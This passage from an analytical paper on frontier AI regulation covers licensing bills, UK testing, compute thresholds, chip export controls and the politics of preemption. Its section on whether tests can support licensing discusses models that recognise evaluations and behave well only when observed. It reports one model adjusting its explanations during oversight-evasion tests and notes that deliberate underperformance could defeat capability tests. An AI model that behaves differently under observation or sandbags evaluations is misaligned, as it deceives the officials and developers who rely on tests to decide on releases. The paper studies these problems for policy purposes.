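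SAFE AI falls somewhere between the two. Government evaluators would test a model before the company deployed it, even internally, and the secretary could block deployment if the model seemed unacceptably dangerous. The act would also make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models and allow limits on the inputs to development.

SAFE AI would be the clearest example of what Schmitter called build-up, because CAISI, which has tested models with their developers' consent, would gain the authority to impose requirements on those developers. MONITOR would build on a practice rather than an institution, since Hashim and colleagues regard it as in effect formalising the administration's current approach. If Congress passed either bill, there would be a good case that voluntary testing had shaped the law.

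If the SAFE AI outline became law, it would be harder to argue that the science of evaluation had caused it. In the sponsors' announcement of the outline, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs published, Jacobs refers to models that break out of test environments and hack other companies, and Beyer refers to recent incidents and expert warnings. These are reasons to want a law whether or not the science of evaluation is mature.

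Other Democrats have proposed requiring approval before release. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reported that Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October would have NIST write standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would verify before release that developers met federal safeguards. Writing standards is NIST's usual work, but developers would have to meet these to sell a model. Representative Pramila Jayapal would go further and license the companies themselves. Her plan, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), includes federal approval for high-risk systems after tests in isolated government facilities, but she has not introduced it as a bill.

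A new statute could also weaken the government's control of releases if it replaced broad existing powers with a narrow one. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated among legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill was weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that included independent testing and government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The outline is much closer to the three bills, though its effect would depend on the legal test for blocking a model.

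None of these proposals had become law by early December. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on FRONTIER and a December vote on a combined package. But he had not formally joined Trahan's revised version. SAFE AI had a Republican sponsor, Maloy, and its text was still open for comment.

### Testing without a licensing law in Britain

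The United Kingdom has one of the world's most capable government testing institutes, UK AISI, but no statute on frontier AI. Testing models is the first step towards licensing them, and UK AISI does this more thoroughly than most governments, but it cannot delay a release.

British ministers had not ruled out legislation. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim more cautiously. More than two years later, the closest thing to such a law was Narayan's amendments on incident reporting, which would not let anyone block a model.

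The contrast with the United States suggests that the quality of testing was not the main obstacle to licensing in Britain. If good evaluations were enough, Britain should have moved towards licensing at least as quickly as the United States did. The US government differed mainly in its power over the companies, since most leading developers are American and need its permission to export. If the British government refused to allow a model, the developer could launch it elsewhere, and British users would be among the last to get it.

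Britain therefore benefits from American review but has little control over it. If the unpublished US framework restricts the sharing of models with foreign governments, as Conner suggests it might, UK AISI could lose access it has no legal right to demand. Britain could pass a law requiring developers to submit models for testing in order to sell them there. Whether a developer complied or stayed away would depend on how much it valued the British market.

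### Whether tests can support a licensing decision

The best technical argument against licensing is that nobody can yet measure the relevant risks well enough. A company can publish a doubtful result with a warning, but an official would have to use it to grant or refuse a licence. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful because it is harder to understand why they act as they do.

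Part of the problem is statistical. If an agent attempts no unauthorised attacks in *n* independent test runs, the true rate of such attacks could still be as high as roughly

3 / *n*

at the usual 95% level of confidence. After 300 clean runs, the rate could be as high as 1%. If customers then used the agent a million times, it might attempt 10,000 attacks. To bring the limit down to one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 clean runs. If each run took eight hours, they would have to keep more than 3,300 agents running continuously to finish in 30 days.

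More runs do not help if a model recognises the test. In a simple case, where the model always behaves well when it knows it is in a test,

*observed rate* = *true rate* × (1 − *share of tests recognised*)

If a model misbehaved in 10% of real tasks but recognised 80% of tests and behaved well in those, testers would see misbehaviour in only 2% of runs. The model would pass a test with a 3% limit.

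OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra show why this is a practical concern. The rate of misaligned outcomes on an internal computer-use benchmark fell from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% for Astra, Tom's Hardware reported. But in tests of whether the model could evade oversight, Astra began to recognise when it was being observed and changed its explanations to suit the study. In the simple model above, if Sol recognised no tests and Astra's true rate were still 18.8%, Astra would have to recognise about 82% of the tests to score 3.4%. A licensing official could not rule this out from the benchmark score alone, although there is no evidence that it happened and OpenAI's other results suggested strong alignment overall.

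Supporters of licensing can reply that a test can be useful without proving a model safe. When UK AISI's testers find a way round a model's safety rules, they have shown that those rules can fail, even if they missed other weaknesses. When testers see a model find a severe flaw in real software, they know it is able to. An official can refuse or restrict a release on such evidence. Tests of capability, such as the NSA's benchmark, are therefore a better basis for a legal threshold than tests of how a model tends to behave, although a model that deliberately underperforms could defeat them too.

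Medicine regulators also make decisions with incomplete evidence. A trial in which none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect is still compatible with a rate of about one in 1,000. Regulators accept this because they can weigh the remaining risk against the benefit and withdraw a medicine later. The comparison is less reassuring for open-weight models, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded. It also assumes that patients don't behave differently because they are in a trial, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

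Without a licensing system, the developer currently normally decides whether to release a model, using the same imperfect tests and with a financial interest in the answer. Immature testing methods are therefore a reason not to treat a pass as proof of safety, but a much weaker reason to leave the decision to the company. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which supports mandatory vetting, suggests either CAISI or licensed private verifiers as the gatekeeper. Private verifiers could add staff more quickly, but unlike CAISI, they would have clients to please.

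The objection is stronger against a single pre-launch test than against licensing in general. SAFE AI's evaluators would work inside the company, where they might be able to examine a model's behaviour in ordinary internal use as well as in formal tests. Officials could also approve a release in stages. A limited preview like the one for GPT-5.6 would let them see how a model behaves in real work, where there is no test for it to recognise, before deciding on a general release.

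## Compute thresholds and compute regulation

Most laws on frontier AI cover models based on the amount of computation used to train them, rather than on any test result. Officials can count this computation even if they don't trust a safety test. Researchers originally used the count to work out how large a model they could train with the resources they had.

### How a planning formula became a legal line

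Developers estimate the computation with the formula

*C* = 6*ND*

Here *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* is the number of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training text. For each token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used the formula and found that prediction errors fell in a regular pattern as training compute grew.

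Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> but below the usual American one of 10<sup>26</sup>. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, was about this size. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is above both thresholds.

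The amount of compute counted under a law can differ from the amount the formula gives. The AI Act's recitals count the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. SB 53 counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but does not mention synthetic data. A developer close to a threshold might therefore get different totals for the same model under the two laws.

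President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, made training compute a legal trigger. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supply, to require companies to report any model they trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4, the leading model of the time, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, or a fifth of that threshold. Less than six weeks later, EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, low enough to cover GPT-4. In January 2025 Biden's Commerce Department used 10<sup>26</sup> again in the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of export controls that the Trump administration dropped in May.

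| Text | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10<sup>26</sup>, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10<sup>25</sup> | A presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can contest | Duties have applied since August 2025 |
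| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | 10<sup>26</sup> | A licence to export unpublished model weights | Dropped before companies had to comply |
| SB 53 (2025) | 10<sup>26</sup> | Duties on frontier developers, most of them only above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | 10<sup>26</sup> | Federal duties on safety frameworks, audits and incident reports | Proposed |

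### The number that outlived its order

The reporting duty ended when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. But Senator Wiener had already used the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in SB 1047 in 2024. SB 53 later made the threshold law in California, and New York and Illinois also adopted it.

The 10<sup>26</sup> threshold has since reappeared in federal proposals. A draft bill that Trahan and Obernolte released in June 2026 would "federalize" the three state laws, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Its main duties would fall on companies that have trained a frontier model and have at least $500 million in revenue, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). California uses the same two criteria for most of its duties. The two legislators' later FRONTIER Act kept the figure of 10<sup>26</sup>, as did a failed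 bill in Utah, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The order's rules on hardware did not last. They had required companies to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, which at full speed could reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about twelve days. The order had also told the Commerce Department to propose requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. SB 1047 would have made cloud companies check the identity of any customer buying enough compute to train a model the bill covered. In SB 53, legislators kept the compute threshold that determines which developers have duties, but left out rules on computing clusters and cloud customers, which would have let officials monitor the supply of computing power.

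A technical measure can therefore outlast the policy that introduced it, but more as a shared term than as a legal requirement. For almost a year after the revocation, no American law in force imposed duties on developers at the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. The threshold became binding again only because California's legislators had their own reasons to regulate.

The threshold was also easy to keep, since a high threshold exempts almost every company and so creates few opponents. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. A year later he signed SB 53, which used the same compute threshold. The bills' different duties probably mattered much more to him than how they counted operations.

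A threshold copied from an earlier rule may also be outdated. In 2023, no known model had reached the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took several times that many to train. At least one model had therefore passed the threshold before SB 53 became law.

### Export controls on chips

None of these thresholds stops a developer from training a larger model. Other rules regulate compute directly by limiting who can buy chips, requiring companies to track them, or restricting what companies do with them. The United States has limited who can buy chips since October 2022, when the Commerce Department began to require licences for exporting the most powerful AI chips to China.

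Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it reached two limits. The first was 4,800 for the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handled. Nvidia's A100 could perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992, just over the limit. The second was 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore sold China the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. In October 2023 the department dropped the data limit and added a measure of processing power relative to a chip's area.

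These controls are binding and highly technical, but they are weak evidence that technical work causes binding rules, because officials started with a security aim and then looked for a measurement that would serve it. The department justified the controls by citing China's military modernisation, weapons programmes and surveillance, and American officials had used calculated performance to control computer exports since at least the early 1990s.

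Research had some influence, since work on scaling laws gave officials a reason to think that access to chips would determine who could build the best models. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published *AI Chips* in 2020, and Saif Khan, who co-wrote it, later worked on technology policy at the White House. But the report was written to inform national security policy, so any influence it had would be ordinary policy advice rather than spillover from work with a more limited purpose.

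The later history of the controls fits Haas's functional spillover better. Once the government controlled chips, it kept finding that it had to control something else to achieve its aim. For example, Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, and Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule about this on 16 November 2026. As with the High Authority, binding authority expanded into new tasks, rather than voluntary work becoming binding.

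A government can also change its policy even when the measurement behind a rule is precise. Nvidia's H200 scores more than three times the 4,800 limit, yet in December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

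Congress may now tighten the controls. In November, legislators circulated chip provisions, drawn from four bills, for the annual defence bill, which often carries other measures because it passes almost every year. The latest version of one of the four, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently stop Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. The Chip Security Act, as introduced, would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location. The House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the final defence bill, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) said Congress might act before the new members took their seats. At the start of December, the provisions were still proposals.

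The push followed a scandal over Nvidia's links to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company. US intelligence officials had concluded that she was a Chinese intelligence asset, and Megaspeed already faced allegations of helping to get restricted chips to China. Nvidia has since said that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. If Congress makes location checks compulsory, it will be much more because of the scandal and the rivalry with China than because engineers made the checks practical.

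### Limits on the inputs to development

Export controls restrict what foreign buyers can obtain but do not limit how much compute an American developer uses at home. Among the federal bills that would set up a regulator for frontier AI, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to setting such a limit. According to Hashim and colleagues, the discussion draft would allow limits on the inputs to AI development. Compute is the most obvious input to limit, since officials can count chips and hours more easily than they can measure the quality of data or researchers.

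The sponsors have not emphasized this power, and the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs did not mention limits on inputs when it announced the outline. It would be unwise to treat the power as settled until the sponsors introduce a bill.

The Sanders-Casar bill, which Crowell & Moring also describes, would go further and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. It defines superintelligence by what a system can do, including accelerating AI research and continuing to run when a person tries to shut it down. Officials would need good evaluations to apply that definition, but they could enforce a compute limit with far less evaluation science, so it is odd to expect evaluation work to lead to compute limits.

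California's proposal is more specific. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without human input. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, companies would report every quarter how they divide their compute, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* also lists disclosure of the compute used to automate AI development among the recommendations. None of this is law, and Wiblin, who supports the cap, notes that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, did not mention the cap when he welcomed the report.

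A cap on the share of compute used for research needs new measurement methods, because a developer could relabel research as something else. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every workload, recording its chips, hours, model and purpose. They argue that basic logging would not be reliable enough if companies had strong reasons to cheat, and that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. The paper came out on 17 November, a day before California released its recommendations, so its publication can hardly have prompted them. The proposed logging and auditing could still determine whether a cap is enforceable.

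Limiting the share of compute that a company spends on improving capabilities may not slow development for long, even if the share is measured accurately. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company spends 66% of its compute on improving capabilities if it is not slowing down, and 20% if it is. If the slowing company's total compute grew to 3.3 times its original size, 20% of it would support as much research as 66% did before. To limit the absolute amount, a regulator would have to keep lowering the share or cap the total.

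It also matters where the freed compute goes. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. If extra safety research takes compute only from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. In the baseline case, this still cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, within one percentage point of the result under the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. The 75% is an assumption, not a forecast, and the improvement depends on how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody knows. But the model shows that a minimum share for safety and a limit on capability research are different policies, and that the first need not delay new capabilities.

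Amodei's outline avoids some of these accounting problems. According to Common Dreams, it includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. A regulator can count the days, but it would still need to know whether the company was secretly using the model in the meantime.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has the most explicit path from evaluation to compute regulation. Developers whose systems cross a compute threshold would have to take part in the bill's testing programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill's text on Congress.wiki would also require the oversight plan based on the test results to outline "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware. So far the bill is evidence only that two senators find this sequence plausible, but it would be a clear case of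 spillover if Congress passed it and later adopted hardware monitoring because of the test results.

### Whether training compute tracks risk

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One reason is that algorithms are becoming more efficient. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations in October 2023 would need only about 4.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> three years later, which is below the EU's threshold. Their estimate is uncertain, and the rate may have changed since. At 14 months, the slow end of their range, the figure would be about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which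 is far below the American threshold.

DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several maths and coding tests with about a third of the compute that triggers the EU's presumption. The model it builds on uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. This excludes R1's further training. In September 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5.

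Training compute also leaves out inference, the computation a model uses when it answers. Each token takes about 2*N* operations to generate, where *N* is the number of parameters in the model, so writing 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes 100 times as much computation as writing 1,000, while the model's training compute stays the same. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a set of abstract puzzles, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute to answer. A threshold on training compute would not distinguish between these two uses of the model.

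Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these limits. The people who drafted California's rules have acknowledged that such numbers are an imperfect starting point, according to Value the Markets' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures*. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute should be used as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, but not to determine what their developers must do. A developer can estimate its compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. A compute threshold also spares almost all small companies, since few can afford 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

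This reply is convincing when crossing the threshold leads to tests or disclosure, because the developer of a harmless model then only has to spend some time and do some paperwork. It is less convincing about dangerous models that fall below the threshold, unless officials can regulate them another way. Under the AI Act they can, because the Commission can designate a model below 10<sup>25</sup> and can also change the threshold. In California only the Legislature can change the threshold, so an efficient and dangerous model could remain outside most of SB 53 for years.

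The reply that a threshold is only a first filter does not work for a cap on training compute, because a cap is the final decision. It would forbid a large but harmless model and allow a smaller, dangerous one. A fixed cap would also become weaker as training became more efficient. If the compute needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, a developer under a cap of 10<sup>27</sup> operations could after two years match what would originally have taken 8 × 10<sup>27</sup>. A power to set bounds, like the one in the SAFE AI draft, would therefore be more useful than a number in a statute, provided that officials could lower the bounds as methods improved. They would need good evidence about efficiency, and developers hold most of it.

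## When political conflict blocks or speeds the step to binding rules

Better evidence about compute or capabilities can make a rule workable, but legislators still have to vote for it and a president or governor usually has to sign it. Public attention, which postfunctionalists expect to constrain leaders, can help a bill pass as well as defeat it. Between 2024 and 2026, American politicians fought repeatedly over who should write AI rules, and fairly similar technical proposals had very different outcomes.

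### Measuring politicisation

To measure politicisation, Hutter and Grande (2014), in *Politicizing Europe in the national electoral arena*, combined attention, the range of actors and the division between them in one index. Grande and Hutter (2015), in *Authority transfer or membership conflict?*, give the formula as

*politicisation* = *salience* × (*actor expansion* + *polarisation*)

They calculate it from newspaper reports. Salience is the average number of relevant articles per day. Actor expansion is the share of statements from people outside the government, such as opposition leaders and campaign groups. Polarisation runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 when two equally intense camps hold opposite positions. For election campaigns, *Methodological Appendix* (Hutter, 2016) instead measures salience as a share of all coded political statements.

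The index averaged 0.26 across 86 national debates about European integration and was highest, at 1.87, in the French debate on the Maastricht treaty. Debates with a referendum averaged 1.01, and the others 0.16. This may be partly because governments hold referendums on questions that already divide people, but a public vote also gives campaigners a date and an audience.

The index is less useful for predicting whether a bill will pass, because it combines attention and disagreement in one number. Suppose newspapers publish two articles a day about an AI bill, half the statements come from outside government, and polarisation is only 0.1. The index is 2 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 1.2. A bill with one article a day, an outside share of 0.6 and polarisation of 0.6 also scores 1.2, but it is probably much less likely to become law. Dür, Hamilton and De Bièvre's *Reacting to the politicization of trade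 policy* defines politicisation as high salience combined with high contestation, so the debate on the first bill would hardly count as politicised.

Public attention to an issue makes it politically risky to do nothing. When voters in both parties want roughly the same rule, a legislator who blocks it has to explain the decision to their own supporters. But a legislator may gain support by blocking the rule if the parties take opposite sides. Most bills need 60 votes in the US Senate, so 41 senators who benefit from the conflict can stop a bill, however much attention it gets.

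A high polarisation score does not show whether people disagree along party lines. A bill can still win a majority when the dispute splits both parties, but may fail to win one when a milder dispute follows party lines.

### SB 1047 and the renamed safety institute

California's SB 1047 failed in 2024 although Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut their models down. The attorney general could have sued developers whose models caused severe harm.

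OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic House speaker. Its supporters included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both chambers passed it by wide margins, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

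In his veto message, Newsom asked for rules based on empirical analysis of AI systems and cited guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was still developing. He thus gave unfinished technical work as one reason for refusing a binding rule, which suggests that the technical work took the rule's place. Lobbying by companies and fellow Democrats could also explain the veto. A year later, SB 53 brought back the vetoed bill's compute threshold and safety plan, but not its shutdown requirement or audits.

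The AI Safety Institute soon faced a less friendly government. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Officials said the new name reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, but Representative Obernolte told the January hearing that the center had kept "many of the same functions", according to MeriTalk. That November it published a comparison of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models with leading American models, which suited an administration worried about competition with China.

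Legislators from both parties have tried to make CAISI permanent. In February 2026, two Democratic and two Republican senators reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would authorise CAISI to develop voluntary guidance and benchmarks. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* lists a software industry association and two AI safety groups among the bill's supporters. In June, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law.

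The committee also protected this consensus on measurement by avoiding harder questions, including the effects of data centres, a subject that angered voters. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte proposed raising CAISI's authorised budget from $20 million a year to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. Representative Luz Rivas, a Democrat, wanted NIST to study how data centres' energy and water use affects nearby communities. She said the Republican majority had threatened to withdraw the data centre bill if she offered her amendment, so she did not.

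### The fights over preemption

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Industry groups supported the moratorium. Governors, consumer advocates and child safety groups objected that it would remove state protections before Congress had replaced them, according to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

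Senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to delete it once it was clearly going to fail. He and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, then tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, and in December Scalise conceded that this had failed too. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, a commentary sympathetic to regulation, describes an opposing coalition that ranged from Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, to Bernie Sanders. Its members agreed that states should be free to regulate AI, but they had no shared idea of what a federal law should require, so they could save state rules without being able to pass a national one.

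Trump tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be challenging those laws. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some federal broadband money. The technology industry welcomed the order, but Democrats and some of Trump's supporters opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

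Agencies were slow to carry out the order. The Justice Department set up the task force in January, but the Commerce Department's review of state laws and several other steps later stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In July the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comments on a statement saying that federal rules could override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

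Colorado had already retreated from its 2024 AI Act by then. Its governor signed a replacement in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the new law relies on notifying people, and the privacy group EPIC complained that it removed many safety and testing requirements. Federal pressure may have contributed, although Colorado's legislature had postponed the original act before Trump signed his order. Connecticut and Illinois passed new AI laws in 2026 despite that pressure.

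In Utah, a letter seems to have been enough to stop a bill. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked at Google, introduced HB 286, which used California's compute and revenue thresholds. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. Large developers with popular chatbots would also have needed a child protection plan. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent.

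On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast credits the White House with helping to stop it, which is plausible given the timing, though the bill might have failed without the letter. In June Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican senator in a primary and won with 69.5% of the vote. State primaries depend on many issues, but defying the White House on AI evidently did not keep him from winning.

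Obernolte and Trahan proposed a compromise in their draft Great American AI Act, released on 4 June. The bill would have given CAISI a statutory basis and $100 million a year for three years. Large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months. In return, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models, but not their use. The audit duties and the limits on states would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

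Safety groups wanted much of this content, but several refused to accept preemption in exchange. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn a minimum standard for state laws into a maximum, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). His group had already run advertisements in Trahan's home state opposing preemption. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the freeze.

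As a single bill, the draft would also have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it into 11 bills and introduced the FRONTIER Act separately. Saxena reports that the research and technology bills cleared the Science Committee, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The agreed technical work advanced a little further once the sponsors had separated it from preemption.

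### The 2026 election

By September 2026, break-ins by AI agents and warnings from company employees had alarmed members of both parties. But House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess, and Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", Solender reports. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and a 56–44 Senate majority in the elections that followed, according to Lau and colleagues.

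In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, Crowell & Moring reports. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Neither party usually wins that large a share of the vote, so many Republican voters must have agreed.

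It is less clear that voters wanted rules for frontier models in particular. The exit poll combined AI with data centres, which raise separate worries about electricity bills, water and noise. Voters in 43 cities approved restrictions on building data centres. The CNBC survey described in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* is more relevant. In it, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress passed rules, and 32% did not. AP reported that 64% of Americans in its September poll with NORC said AI had developed "too fast". Neither result gives much guidance on the audits or incident definitions that legislators would have to choose.

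Two rival groups with donors from the AI industry spent heavily on the elections. Leading the Future, whose donors include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light federal regulation and spent at least $54 million. Public First, whose donors include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, supports stricter rules and says it spent more than $63 million.

Much of the money went to one Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million on the race. That is more than twice what Congress had appropriated for CAISI for all of fiscal 2026. CNBC counted slightly more, with about $15 million supporting Bores and $8.3 million opposing him. He lost 39% to 35%.

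Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its 85% success rate is weak evidence of influence. According to Sledge, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general election races. Sledge's interviewees think the groups had noticed how unpopular AI was becoming. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

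Who won seats may have the more lasting effect on the technical content of rules. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped design Colorado's AI law, will enter the House in January 2027. They know from experience which provisions survived and which companies fought hardest.

After the election, the leading proposals in Congress moved away from preemption. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that replaced the July version's ban on new state obligations with "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place. The change removed the main objection of state legislators and safety groups, and it may bring more Democratic support. But Obernolte, the Republican who helped write the bill, had not agreed to the change, and Trahan may have lost his support.

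### Comparing the cases

The ratings of salience and party division in this table are rough judgements, not index scores.

| Case | Salience | Party division | Industry position | Ready technical template | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | High in California | Low; Democrats disagreed with each other | Mostly opposed | Partial: company frameworks and a compute threshold | Veto; some content returned in SB 53 |
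| CAISI's renaming and codification bills, 2025–26 | Low | Low | Some industry groups supportive | Yes, for tests and voluntary guidance | Most functions kept; no new authority |
| State-law moratorium, July 2025 | Moderate | Low in the final vote | Industry groups supportive | None | Senate deleted it 99–1 |
| Preemption order, December 2025 | Moderate | Moderate; some Republicans also opposed it | Supportive | None | Pressure on states; most frontier laws unaffected |
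| Utah's HB 286, February 2026 | Low | Low; Republicans disagreed with each other | Unclear | Yes: California's law | Died in the state Senate |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Rising | Low among sponsors | Wanted preemption; divided on duties | Yes: state laws and CAISI | Split into smaller bills |
| Federal bills, autumn 2026 | High | Moderate in Congress; sharper with the president | Divided | Yes: state laws and earlier bills | Preemption narrowed; no law by early December |

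The same few companies and campaign groups appear in most of these cases, and each defeat influenced the next attempt, so the cases are not independent. They can show that a proposed condition is wrong or too simple, but not how often it holds.

### Four possible conditions

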